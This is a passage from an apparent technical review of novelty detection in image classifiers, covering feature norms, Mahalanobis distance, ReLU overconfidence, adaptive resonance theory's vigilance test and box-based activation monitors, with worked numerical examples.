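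Random noise and plain-color images usually had small norms. Müller and Hein suggest that images with little color variation give a network little to respond to. The first premise is therefore most reliable for inputs that are clearly not photographs, and least reliable for natural images of unknown objects, such as an unknown moth.

The norms also vary widely around their averages. In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, many of the novel images had fairly small norms. Rejecting inputs with small norms would catch only some of the novel images, and rejecting those with large norms would miss the noise.

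Results from small networks still tend to support the premise that familiar inputs activate features more strongly than novel ones. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) compared activations in a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10. Familiar photographs activated the features more than pictures of textures did. The difference was larger when the team used each feature's strongest response anywhere in the image instead of the usual average over all positions, so averaging can hide part of the difference.

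| Network and training | Response to novel images |
|---|---|
| Small network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes (Vaze and colleagues) | Smaller feature norms than for familiar images |
| ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 (Hassan and colleagues) | Lower activations on pictures of textures |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (Sun and colleagues) | Uneven activations, with a few features far above the familiar range |
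| Range of ImageNet classifiers, with and without pretraining (*Mahalanobis++*) | Often larger norms for natural images, usually smaller ones for noise |

Müller and Hein examined several vision transformers and found that feature norms can behave differently in networks with the same design but different training. One network was trained with augreg, a tuned combination of image distortions and constraints on the weights, and its feature norms varied little between classes or images. A second started from the same pretrained network, but its final training stage used a different learning rate and different distortions. It classified slightly more accurately, but its norms varied strongly. A network's design and accuracy therefore aren't enough to predict how its feature norms will behave, so they have to be measured.

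### How a distance score can accept silence

An unreliable norm causes errors even in detectors that don't look for a weak response. Müller and Hein found that their Mahalanobis detector, which measures the distance to the nearest class average, accepted a vector of zeros. It should have rejected the vector easily, since no class has an average near zero.

In one experiment on SwinV2-B, the feature vectors of novel images from NINCO were multiplied by a constant, while those of familiar images were left unchanged. At the vectors' original length, the detector wrongly accepted 58.2% of the novel images as familiar. It rejected all of them when the length was doubled, and accepted all of them when the length was halved or reduced further. This held even at zero length, so an input that activated no features at all would have counted as familiar.

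The cause lies in how the method measures distance. For a feature vector φ and a class average μ, the squared distance is

(φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ),

where Σ describes how much the features vary around their class averages. With a single feature, this is the squared difference divided by the variance. The method uses one Σ for all classes, which works if every class has about the same spread.

Suppose a model has one feature and two equally common classes. Photographs of a small gray moth produce activations that average about 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Photographs of a large patterned moth produce activations that average 10, with a standard deviation of 4. The variances are 0.25 and 16, so the shared variance is about 8.1. When scaled by the shared variance, the squared distance between an activation of zero and the gray moth's average is only about 0.5, compared with 16 when scaled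 by the gray moth's own variance.

In this example, a strongly patterned moth with an activation of 16 is at a squared distance of 4.4 from its class average. If the detector's threshold is loose enough to accept that moth as familiar, the detector also accepts an input that produces no activation at all. It still rejects an activation of 20 as novel, because the squared distance is 12.3.

SwinV2-B had the same problem on a larger scale. Its feature norms varied far more, both between and within classes, than the method assumes. Images with large norms received high novelty scores and images with small norms received low ones, whether or not they were familiar. This also explains why the method often missed noise and plain-color images, which look nothing like photographs. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted more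 than 10% of its images as familiar. SwinV2-B failed 10 of the tests, and a vision transformer pretrained on captioned images failed 14.

### What normalization repairs and what it removes

The fix is to divide each feature vector by its own norm before computing the class averages, the shared variation and the distances. Vectors then all have a length of 1 and differ only in direction, so multiplying a novel image's activations by 0.5 or 2 no longer changes its score. With this change, SwinV2-B and the transformer pretrained on captions passed all 17 synthetic tests, and SwinV2-B wrongly accepted 31.3% of the NINCO photographs instead of 58.2%.

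Normalization also made the classes more alike in spread. Before it, the familiar images that the detector wrongly rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Afterward they came from 728, which is closer to the even distribution expected if the shared estimate of spread suited every class. The augreg transformer gained nothing from normalization because its norms were already consistent. This supports the view that uneven norms, rather than a deeper fault in the distance method, caused the failures.

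However, normalization removes the differences in strength that a detector needs if it treats weak activation as a sign of novelty. The unknown moth with faint traces of species A's markings again becomes identical to the clear photograph of A, and the detector can recognize novelty only by an unusual pattern of activations. If all activations are zero, there is no pattern, and normalizing would require dividing by zero, so a designer has to add a separate rule for that case.

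Some detectors do better if they keep part of the norm. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested its own novelty score, FOLD, on a 200-class version of ImageNet. It measured separation as the difference between the average scores of familiar and novel inputs, divided by the spread of the scores. Separation was 1.61 without normalization, 1.69 with partial normalization, and 0.52 with full normalization.

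These results are compatible because the norm's usefulness depends on the detector. For the Mahalanobis method, the norm mostly reflected differences among the familiar classes, and removing it improved detection. For FOLD, the norm provided much of the information that distinguished novel inputs from familiar ones. A raw norm therefore can't be relied on as a measure of novelty without checking what it varies with in the network being used.

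### Why confidence grows with distance

Before the work on feature norms, *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, presented "fooling images" that people can't recognize but that networks classify with high confidence. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that deliberate changes to ordinary images can also mislead a detector, by lowering the familiarity score of a familiar image or raising that of a novel one.

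Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, in a very large class of networks, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number turns it into a confident error. Finding such inputs therefore doesn't require a careful search.

The theorem concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input when that input is positive, and zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network computes a single linear formula. There are finitely many patterns, so they divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own formula.

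Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it outward along a straight line, or ray, from the origin. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and later return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class k is

α(vₖ · x) + aₖ,

where vₖ and aₖ are the weights and the constant for that class in the final region. The class with the largest value of vₖ · x pulls ahead of all the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α, apart from a constant.

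Suppose there are two classes, the constants are zero, and the leading class is ahead by 0.5. Softmax gives it a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁰·⁵), or 62%. At ten times the original distance, the lead is 5 and the probability is 99.3%. At twenty times, the lead is 10 and the probability is 99.995%. The linear formula keeps increasing the lead in a part of the space where there were no training examples to correct it, even though the input has become no more like a member of the class.

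The proof covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers. It also allows leaky ReLU, a common variant of ReLU, and average and max pooling. The input must be free to grow without limit. No two classes may have identical weights in the final region, because their logits would then differ by a constant. The result holds for almost every direction, since two classes can tie exactly along a few. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the weights very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it, unless its output is constant.

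The theorem about confidence also implies that as an input moves outward along almost any ray, it eventually activates some features in the last layer more and more strongly. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the first premise. The lead of one logit over another is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant, so with fixed weights, it can grow without limit only if some activations do too. The one clear exception is a ray along which every feature in that layer eventually becomes inactive and stays inactive. All the classes then have weights of zero in the final region, which breaks the theorem's condition that the weights differ between classes.

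The max-logit score can still detect novel inputs in some directions, because the theorem guarantees only that the top logit's lead over the others grows, and the top logit itself can stay low. Logits of −5 and −10 give the leading class a probability of 99.3%, but a detector with a max-logit threshold of 3 would still reject the input. The feature norm fails even in these directions, because it grows whether the logits rise or fall.

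Kang and colleagues found that the signal from unusual images weakens as it passes through a network, which is compatible with novel inputs activating features strongly. Their rotated digits and noisy photographs differed from familiar images more in direction than in magnitude. A network that passes on only a small share of an unusual input can still respond strongly if the input's magnitude is large enough.

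### Bounded images

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because every pixel has a minimum and a maximum brightness, so its value can't grow without limit. They tested experimentally how much protection this limit offers.

Researchers generated 10,000 images of random noise and found the smallest number by which they could multiply each image's pixel values to make a network 99.9% confident about it. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. When the researchers brought those values back into range, the networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the images.

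With limited pixel values, the network is no longer guaranteed to fail, but it still can. However, someone constructed these noise images using the network's output as a guide. Ordinary noise produced a milder result. The CIFAR-10 network gave it an average top probability of 82.5%, compared with 94.9% for familiar test images.

### Features that fade with distance

Overconfidence far from the training data isn't inevitable for classifiers in general. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, an older type in which each unit responds to how close the input is to a stored training example. The logit of class k is

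fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²),

where xₗ is a training example, αₖₗ is its weight for the class, and γ sets how quickly the response fades. If γ is 1, a unit's response is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and about 0.0001 at a distance of 3. Far from every training example, all the units are nearly silent, all the logits are near zero, and each of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. The paper proves this and calculates how far away an input must be for the probabilities to come within a chosen margin of 1/K.

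In a network of this kind, the first premise holds by construction for distant inputs. A radial basis unit measures how close an input is to an example and responds most strongly at that example, whereas a ReLU unit measures how far an input extends in a certain direction, and its response has no peak. If "eyespot" is a direction, an input can extend further along it than any real moth does, and the activation will keep rising.

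In 2018, Hein and colleagues described obtaining a similar guarantee for standard neural networks as a very important open problem. Their own method, which has no guarantee, added noise images to the training data and trained the network to give every class the same probability on them. A stronger version also searched near each noise image for the input on which the network was most confident and trained on that input.

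With the stronger version, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest possible with ten classes. On house numbers it fell from 80.0% to 26.3%. On photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much like those in CIFAR-10 but show other objects, it stayed at 76.4%. Training on noise lowers a network's confidence on noise and on some other inputs that look very different from its training photographs, but has little effect when an ordinary photograph shows a novel object.

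### Remedies with guarantees

In *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) gave the first proof that a modified ReLU network has low confidence far from its training data. They kept the classifier's ranking of the classes and added two simple density models, which estimate how common an input is among familiar images and among images in general. The final probability is a weighted average of the classifier's output and an even split over the classes, and the weights depend on the two densities.

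For example, suppose a network with ten classes is certain of its answer, but the input's density is 99 times as high under the general model as under the familiar one. The classifier's answer then gets a weight of 1% and the even split gets 99%, so the probability of the top class is 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 10%, or 10.9%. The general model has wider curves than the familiar one, so its density falls more slowly with distance. Far enough out, its density is always much higher, and the probabilities approach an even split however confident the classifier is.

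The same formula limits confidence across a whole neighborhood of an input. Meinke and Hein used it to draw regions around 200 noise images, within which their model's confidence could not exceed 1.1 times an even split among the classes. They then searched the same regions for the image that most misled each of several other detectors. For a standard network, the search always found an image that the network classified more confidently than a typical familiar one. Most of the other detectors also failed on most datasets, though they had looked reliable on ordinary noise.

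The guarantee doesn't extend to novel images that resemble the training data. The guaranteed model reached an AUROC of 94.2% at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. A network trained on the same general images but without the density models reached 95.3%, and a standard network reached 87.3%. The gain over the standard network on similar images came from training on examples of other things, while the density models handled images far from the training data.

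Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, found a guarantee that needs no density model. They added an extra class for novel inputs and computed its logit from the squares of the activations, with positive weights. Ordinary logits grow only in proportion to the activations, so the extra class's logit eventually exceeds them as the activations grow. Suppose there is a single feature z, a known class has the logit 2z, and the extra class has the logit 0.1z² − 5. At an activation of 3, the known class has the higher logit, 6 compared with −4.1. At an activation of 30, the extra class has the higher logit, 85 compared with 60.

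Rashid and colleagues proved that, with this addition, confidence in a known class can't approach 100% as an input moves infinitely far away. For ReLU networks, they also proved that almost every such input ends up in the extra class. To catch novel images closer to the training data, they trained the extra class on a separate set of outliers.

Their method reverses the first premise by treating an activation far above the familiar range as evidence of novelty. Meinke and Hein's method doesn't depend on the features' response. Neither method makes a lack of response a sign that an input is unfamiliar. The underlying network's features can still respond strongly under both methods, which correct only the conclusion the system draws from that response.

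### Classifiers in recent tests

The design of many newer networks prevents this unlimited growth. Layer normalization, which is standard in transformers, rescales the activations for each input separately, so the logits that follow can't exceed a fixed bound. Rashid and colleagues note that such networks therefore don't become arbitrarily confident far from the data. Batch normalization doesn't bound the logits in this way, because it relies on statistics from the training images. Networks with bounded logits can still be confidently wrong, since a lead of 10 between two classes gives a probability of 99.995% and can easily fall within the bound.

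Novel images still receive high scores in recent measurements. Hassan and colleagues tested Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, two ImageNet classifiers that use layer normalization, on five collections of novel images. They used the highest softmax probability as the score and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. Swin-B wrongly accepted 61.3% of the novel images, and ConvNeXt-B accepted 78.1%. Better training reduces this error considerably. Among the 44 classifiers in *Mahalanobis++*, the corresponding share of novel images wrongly accepted ranged from 27% to 72% and was lowest for the most accurate classifier.

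These tests are from 2025 and 2026, but Swin and ConvNeXt date from 2021 and 2022. The results show that overconfidence persisted after the change to layer normalization. They don't cover the general-purpose models of late 2026, which were trained on far more kinds of images.

Some detectors also failed the tests in a way that changing the threshold can't fix. DICE, which discards most of the logit weights, reached an AUROC of 84.2% on ConvNeXt-B but only 35.3% on Swin-B, well below chance. ASH, which prunes activations, fell from 86.0% to 16.5% on the same two models. An AUROC that low means that the detector usually ranked novel images as more familiar than familiar ones. Reversing ASH's score on Swin-B would have given 83.5%, so the activations did contain a useful signal, but the score used it in the wrong direction.

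A designer who has only familiar images can't tell by adjusting the threshold whether novel ones will score higher or lower. Capping the activations also affected the models unevenly. It raised the energy score's AUROC from 62.5% to 85.5% on Swin-B but only from 87.3% to 87.5% on ConvNeXt-B.

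## Adaptive resonance theory and its vigilance test

The detectors described so far use the strength of a network's response to measure familiarity, so they can miss a novel input that produces a strong response. Adaptive resonance theory (ART) uses the response only to choose a candidate from the stored categories. The network then compares the input with that category's template and rejects the category if the two match too poorly, however strong the response was.

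Stephen Grossberg introduced adaptive resonance theory (ART) in 1976 as a theory of how brains learn. He and Gail Carpenter later developed it into several working networks. The theory addresses the problem of learning new things quickly without losing useful old knowledge, which Grossberg calls the stability-plasticity dilemma in *Acetylcholine Neuromodulation in Normal and Abnormal Learning and Memory* (2017).

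As Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen (1991) point out in *Fuzzy ART*, if a network learns by correcting errors, an update large enough to remove the error on one example would wipe out much of what it had learned from others. Such networks therefore learn slowly. An ART network changes a category only when the input already matches it well enough, and stores anything else in a new category. This novelty test was originally meant to protect memories rather than to warn of unfamiliar inputs.

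### Resonance and reset

An ART network has a level of feature detectors and a level of categories. An input activates some features, which send signals up through learned weights, and the network selects the category that receives the strongest signal. That category sends its template, the pattern of features learned for it, back down to the feature level. Active features that match the template stay on, and the others switch off.

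A separate part of the network, the orienting subsystem, compares what remains with the original input. It resets the winning category if

ρ|I| > |X*|,

where |I| is the number of features in the input, |X*| is the number still active after the comparison, and ρ is the vigilance, a number from 0 to 1. Suppose an input has 10 features and the template confirms 7. A vigilance of 0.8 causes a reset, because 8 is more than 7, but a vigilance of 0.6 doesn't.

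Without a reset, the network enters resonance, a state in which the matched features and the category keep each other active long enough for the weights to change. After a reset, the rejected category stays off, the original features return, and the category with the next strongest signal becomes the candidate.

ART can therefore recognize a novel input even when the input activates many features at first, because the activity falls only when no template accounts for those features.

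### Fuzzy ART step by step

The first ART network for practical use, ART 1, accepted only features that were either present or absent. Fuzzy ART extends it to graded values. *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch, 2019) describes Fuzzy ART as arguably the most widely used ART model. Fuzzy ART processes each input in six steps. In the formulas, |x| is the sum of a vector's components, and x ∧ y takes the smaller of each pair of components.

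1. **Complement coding.** The network takes M feature values between 0 and 1, written as a, and appends the complement of each: I = (a, 1 − a). For example, (0.3, 0.3) becomes (0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7). Every input then has the same total, M.
2. **Choice.** Each category j has a weight vector wⱼ and gets the choice activation Tⱼ = |I ∧ wⱼ| / (α + |wⱼ|), where the choice parameter α is a small positive number. The category with the highest value, J, becomes the candidate.
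3. **Match.** The network computes |I ∧ wJ| / |I|.
4. **Vigilance test.** It accepts the candidate if the match is at least ρ.
5. **Search.** If the candidate fails, the network excludes it for the rest of the presentation and returns to the choice step.
6. **Learning.** An accepted category's new weights are β(I ∧ wJ) + (1 − β)wJ, where β is the learning rate. With β = 1, known as fast learning, the template immediately shrinks to what it shares with the input.

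Unused categories start with every weight at 1, so they match any input perfectly. If no established category passes the vigilance test, the search ends with an unused one.

With complement coding, each category corresponds to a box in feature space. With fast learning, it is the smallest box that contains every input the category has accepted. The box's size, the sum of its side lengths, is M − |w|. If the box would have size S after expanding to include a new input, the match is 1 − S/M. The vigilance test therefore limits the size of every box to M(1 − ρ).

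Suppose there are two features and the vigilance is 0.6, so no box may be larger than 0.8. One category covers the range from 0 to 0.4 on both features, and another contains a single input at (0.7, 0.7). A new input arrives at (0.5, 0.5). If α is negligible, the large category has the higher choice activation, 0.83 versus 0.80. But expanding it to include the input would give a box of size 1.0 and a match of 0.5, so the network resets that category. The small category needs a box of size 0.4, which gives a match of 0.8, so the network accepts it. An input at (0.9, 0) would fail the vigilance test for both categories, so the network would create a third.

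### Strength of activation and quality of match

Choice and match have the same numerator but different denominators. When α is negligible, choice activation is the share of the template that the input contains, and match is the share of the input that the template contains.

The table shows four inputs with two versions of a category. Without complement coding, the template is (0.2, 0.2). With it, the category is a box from 0.2 to 0.4 on both features.

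| Input | Activation, no complement coding | Match, no complement coding | Activation, complement coding | Match, complement coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| (0.9, 0.8) | 1 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| (0.05, 0.05) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | undefined | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Without complement coding, the first two inputs produce the same activation because both contain the whole template, so a detector based on activation strength cannot tell them apart. Only the match shows that most of (0.9, 0.8) is unaccounted for, and a vigilance of 0.6 rejects just that input.

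The opposite error appears in the third row, where a very faint input matches perfectly because the template covers all of it. In Tversky's terms, activation falls when the template has features the input lacks, and match falls when the input has features the template lacks. The familiarity hypothesis concerns familiar features missing from the input, so without complement coding it corresponds to activation rather than match.

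Complement coding makes match sensitive to both. A low value in the first half of the vector becomes a high value in the second half, so the absence of a feature also counts in the comparison with the template. Complement coding also lowers the activation for (0.9, 0.8).

A completely silent input still gets a match of 0.60 with this box, just enough to pass. In this example, a silent input's match is 1 minus the upper edge of the box, so a box from 0.6 to 0.8 would give a match of 0.2 and the network would reject the input. The vigilance test therefore rejects a silent input only when comparing it with categories whose features normally respond strongly.

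Gaussian ART, a variant from 1996, handles weakly responding categories better because each category has its own average and spread. Its match is e^(−d²/2), where d² is the squared distance from the category's average, scaled by the category's variances. The small gray moth in the earlier Mahalanobis example had an average activation of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An input with zero activation is four standard deviations away, so its match with the gray moth is about 0.0003.

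### What happens after a rejection

When every established category fails the vigilance test, the network recruits an unused one and learns the input. *Fuzzy ART* has no separate output for "unknown". A designer can record each recruitment as a sign of novelty, but with fast learning the sign appears only once for a given input, because the new template is a copy of that input and matches it perfectly the next time. A second, identical specimen of an unknown moth species would count as familiar even though nobody had identified the first.

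The network returns "unknown" only while learning is off, either permanently after training has ended or temporarily until someone supplies the correct answer.

An ART network can also reach a point where no input counts as novel. Carpenter and colleagues presented random points from a square to a Fuzzy ART network with a vigilance of 0.4. The boxes representing its categories grew in size and number until eight of them covered the whole square, so every possible input fell inside an existing category.

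### Match tracking and the option to abstain

In *ARTMAP*, Carpenter, Grossberg and Reynolds (1991) extended ART so that a wrong prediction raises vigilance. ARTMAP links two ART networks, one that sorts the inputs and one that sorts the correct answers. Suppose a mushroom matches a category at 0.80, and the category predicts "edible" when the correct answer is "poisonous". The network raises its vigilance to just above 0.80, which resets the category and restarts the search. This process, called match tracking, produces categories that are as broad as possible without causing errors in training.

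However, match tracking doesn't set the threshold for novelty, because it needs the correct answer to reveal a mistake, and vigilance returns to a baseline before the next input. Its value for learning is also in some doubt. In a 2003 study by Anagnostopoulos and Georgiopoulos, cited by Brito da Silva and colleagues, networks without match tracking were simpler and generalized better.

The network always guesses when the baseline is zero, but with a higher baseline it returns "I don't know" when no category matches well enough. Carpenter and colleagues compared baselines of 0 and 0.7 on the task of classifying mushrooms as edible or poisonous, using 8,124 descriptions from 23 species. The table gives averages over 10 runs on mushrooms outside the training set, along with the range in the number of categories.

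| Training examples | Wrong, baseline 0 | Wrong, baseline 0.7 | No answer, baseline 0.7 | Categories, baseline 0 | Categories, baseline 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9% | 0.4% | 58.5% | 1–5 | 3–5 |
| 30 | 12.4% | 0.9% | 36.8% | 4–6 | 14–18 |
| 125 | 4.4% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 5–14 | 33–37 |
| 500 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 9–22 | 48–64 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.5% | 7–18 | 53–66 |

With 125 training examples, the higher baseline vigilance reduced wrong answers by 3.7 percentage points and correct answers by 12.5. That is worthwhile if someone is going to eat the mushroom, but not if mistakes do little harm.

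The difference comes from how much detail the templates keep. Each description has 22 feature values, so a match of 0.7 requires a template to share at least 16 of them. With a baseline vigilance of zero, one "poisonous" template had shrunk to five values, so a mushroom could match it while differing from earlier examples in the other 17.

The results show that vigilance can make a network abstain when it has little experience, but not that vigilance detects new classes, since every test mushroom was either edible or poisonous and the network had usually seen examples of both.

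### Tests on unfamiliar classes

Carpenter, Rubin and Streilein (1997) tested new classes directly in *Threshold Determination for ARTMAP-FD Familiarity Discrimination*. They simulated radar reflections from 36 aircraft that differed in the position and length of their wings, and trained the network on half of them. A vigilance test could separate familiar aircraft from unfamiliar ones, but only with vigilance close to 1, which produced too many categories. They also tried training with a vigilance of zero and applying a threshold to the match afterward. This worked less well than a measure based on activation:

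φ = TJ / TJ(max),

where TJ(max) is the highest choice activation the winning category can produce. Any input inside the category's box gets a φ of 1.

Match is a worse guide because it depends on the size of the box. In the earlier example, an input inside the large category has a match of 0.6, while the input at (0.5, 0.5) has a match of 0.8 with the small category despite lying outside it. A threshold on match that accepts the first must also accept the second. Their φ values, 1 and 0.8, rank them correctly. In these tests with complement coding, the best category's response relative to its own maximum was therefore a better novelty signal than match, the quantity that vigilance controls.

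In *Familiarity Discrimination of Radar Pulses*, Granger, Grossberg and colleagues repeated the test on real pulses from 12 ships' navigation radars. They trained the network on nine and held out three. It accepted 95% of new pulses from the familiar radars and wrongly accepted 2% of pulses from the unfamiliar ones. A method that compared each pulse with its 25 nearest training examples did about as well, with 93% and 2%, but it had to store 446 pulses, while the network used as much memory as 21 pulses would take.

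Carpenter and colleagues tried two methods of setting the threshold. One requires examples of classes absent from training. The other needs only familiar data, because it uses mistakes made during training as stand-ins for novelty. When an aircraft first activates a category belonging to a different aircraft, its φ is roughly what an unfamiliar aircraft might produce.

With a single view of each of the 36 simulated aircraft, the stand-ins gave a threshold that accepted 77% of familiar targets and 24% of unfamiliar ones. The best threshold in hindsight did little better, at 77% and 23%, so even the optimum was poor. Combining 100 views improved these rates to 99% and 6%. The stand-ins probably worked well because the unfamiliar aircraft were variants of the familiar ones, and a different kind of object might not resemble a mix-up between two known aircraft.

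### Choosing vigilance

An ART user sets the vigilance instead of choosing the number of categories in advance, which Brito da Silva and colleagues consider a difficult choice. Their survey lists adapting vigilance among ART's open problems. Grossberg's principle is to keep vigilance as low as past success allows, which saves memory and favors general categories, but a system that must notice unfamiliar inputs needs high vigilance.

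High vigilance is only one cause of excess categories. Without complement coding, templates can only shrink toward zero. A template that has shrunk to (0.05, 0.05) matches an input of (0.5, 0.5) at 0.1, so the network keeps adding categories. *Fuzzy ART* reports that when the same sequence of random points was presented without complement coding, new categories continued to appear instead of stopping at eight. Carpenter also attributes excess categories to the rule that only the winning category learns, which causes problems when fast learning is combined with noisy data. Distributed ART, a later design, spreads the learning over several categories.

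Whether a network accepts a new input can also depend on the order of its training data. Suppose two networks each have one feature, fast learning and a vigilance of 0.6, so that no box may be longer than 0.4. The first receives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 in that order, so it groups the first two and gives 0.7 its own category. The second receives them in reverse order, so it groups 0.7 with 0.4 and gives 0.1 its own category. With learning then turned off, the first network accepts an input of 0.9, which has a match of 0.8 to the category at 0.7. The second rejects it because a box would have to stretch from 0.4 to 0.9, which gives a match of 0.5.

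*Distributed dual vigilance fuzzy adaptive resonance theory learns online, retrieves arbitrarily-shaped clusters* (2019) offers a partial remedy. It uses a loose vigilance for whole clusters and a strict one for the smaller templates inside them. When the designer can't arrange the inputs beforehand, the method also needs a module that merges clusters afterward.

### The biological evidence

Grossberg locates the orienting subsystem partly in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, and cites recordings from animals. Sakurai recorded from rats that had to judge whether a tone was the same as the previous one, and found that the activity of some hippocampal cells correlated with correct responses to a mismatch. Brincat and Miller recorded from monkeys learning to associate pairs of objects. Cells in the prefrontal cortex tracked the learning, while cells in the hippocampus reflected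 whether a guess was right or wrong. Grossberg also proposes that acetylcholine, a chemical that some brain cells release after unexpected events, adjusts vigilance.

These findings are compatible with ART, but any theory in which the brain compares an input with a memory also predicts cells that respond to a mismatch. The monkey result concerns mistaken guesses, so it is closer to match tracking than to the vigilance test.

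The evidence from amnesia has competing explanations too. If damage to the hippocampus disables reset, ART predicts that the patient can learn only very broad categories. Knowlton and Squire found that people with amnesia did as well as others on easy categorization tasks but far worse on demanding ones, and inferred that the brain has two memory systems. Zaki and colleagues fitted the same data with a single system that compares each item with stored examples, assuming that people with amnesia are less sensitive to differences. Grossberg argues that low sensitivity plays the same role as low vigilance. Because all three accounts fit the data, this evidence gives little reason to prefer ART.

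*Neural Dynamics of Autistic Repetitive Behaviors and Fragile X Syndrome* states that psychological and neurobiological data support all of ART's main predictions. These studies don't justify so strong a claim. Even firm evidence about brains would not show whether a vigilance test works well in a machine. The radar experiments are more relevant to that question.

### Fixed inputs and Deep ARTMAP

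An ART network can add new categories but not new features. The mushroom network received 22 observable properties chosen in advance. If a new species differed only in some other property, it could match a familiar mushroom perfectly, and the network would accept it even at a vigilance of 1. The radar networks had the same limit, whether their inputs had 15 components (for the ships' radars) or as many as 2,400 (for the simulated aircraft).

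Melton, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2025) relax one part of this design in *Deep ARTMAP*. They connect several ART networks in a chain, each receiving a different transformation of the same input. Categories at one level divide into finer categories at the next. For example, the word "bird" could lead to groups of photographs of different species, and each group of photographs to a set of songs. A transformation can be any function, so a designer could use the features of a trained deep network.

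The paper presents an algorithm and software but no experiments. According to the paper, the choice and order of the transformations strongly affect the resulting categories, and finding a useful arrangement may take repeated trials. If the features came from a deep network, the vigilance test would also miss any differences between inputs that the network had already removed.

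## Comparing activations with a stored class pattern

A test like ART's vigilance test can also run on the activations of a trained deep network. A detector stores a pattern of activations for each class, looks up the pattern for the class the network predicts, and rejects the input if its activations differ too much from that pattern. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) borrowed their version from program analysis rather than from ART. Engineers use program analysis to calculate bounds on the values a program can produce.

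### Boxes around each class's activations

Their monitor checks activations in one or more layers near the network's output. To build it, they run the training images through the trained network and keep the activations of those it classifies correctly. They cluster these activations within each class and draw the tightest box around each cluster by recording every unit's lowest and highest values. For a new input, the monitor accepts the network's prediction if the activations lie inside any of the predicted class's boxes. Otherwise it returns "do not know".

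In the paper's worked example, the monitored layer has two units. Training inputs from one class give activations of 0.3 to 0.52 on the first unit and 0.45 to 0.51 on the second. For the other class, the ranges are 0 to 0.04 and 0.27 to 0.39. If the network predicts the first class, the monitor rejects activations of (0.1, 0.48) because the first unit responds too weakly, and (0.9, 0.48) because it responds too strongly. It also rejects (0.02, 0.3), which would fit the other class. Whether an activation of zero counts as a warning depends on the class and the unit. For the second class, zero is normal on the first unit, where three of the five training inputs produced it, but is outside the range for the second unit.

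A box checks each unit separately, so it can accept combinations that never occurred in training. Suppose a moth species has two color forms. One activates the first unit at 2.5 to 3 and the second at 0 to 0.5, and the other does the reverse. One box around both forms runs from 0 to 3 on each unit, so it accepts an input that activates neither unit. Two boxes, one for each form, reject it. Henzinger and colleagues found that clustering the activations this way can make the monitor substantially more precise.

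The monitor never rejects an input used to build it. If no further familiar input would enlarge the boxes, every rejected input is one that doesn't belong to the predicted class. But a designer can't confirm this condition from a finite set of images. For German traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, the boxes were too tight, and the team enlarged them by 10%. Acceptances have no matching guarantee, because a novel input can land inside a box.

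The team also tried other shapes. Balls were too coarse because they have the same radius for every unit. Octagons, which are boxes with extra diagonal limits, fit more tightly. But on handwritten digits, boxes in four layers caught more errors with fewer false alarms than octagons in one layer, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also uses boxes, which were chosen after a preliminary study of more complex shapes, partly because they take little memory to store and little computation to check.

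These experiments used small networks, with 40 or 84 units in the last hidden layer. Hard limits are more likely to cause false alarms in larger networks. If each unit independently went outside its range on 1 familiar image in 1,000, a monitor with 40 units would raise a false alarm on about 4% of familiar images. With the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, the rate would be about 87%. Real units don't vary independently, so the true increase would be smaller.

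Another difficulty is that new classes can keep appearing. *Into the unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021) later addressed this setting. The usual response is to retrain the classifier on a larger dataset, but this changes the activations, so the old boxes no longer apply.

### What small class weights discard

A graded similarity is less fragile than a box, because one stray unit changes it only slightly. Rabinowitz and colleagues' detector, COSTARR, uses such a similarity. It is based on their attenuation hypothesis, which concerns the weights that turn features into logits.

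For each class, the network gives most features a weight close to zero because those features matter mainly for other classes. These small weights help it tell known classes apart, but they also hide evidence of novelty. If an input activates a feature that its predicted class normally lacks, a near-zero weight keeps that feature from affecting the class's logit. According to Rabinowitz and colleagues, this is why logit-based detectors detect when familiar features are absent but not when unexpected ones appear.

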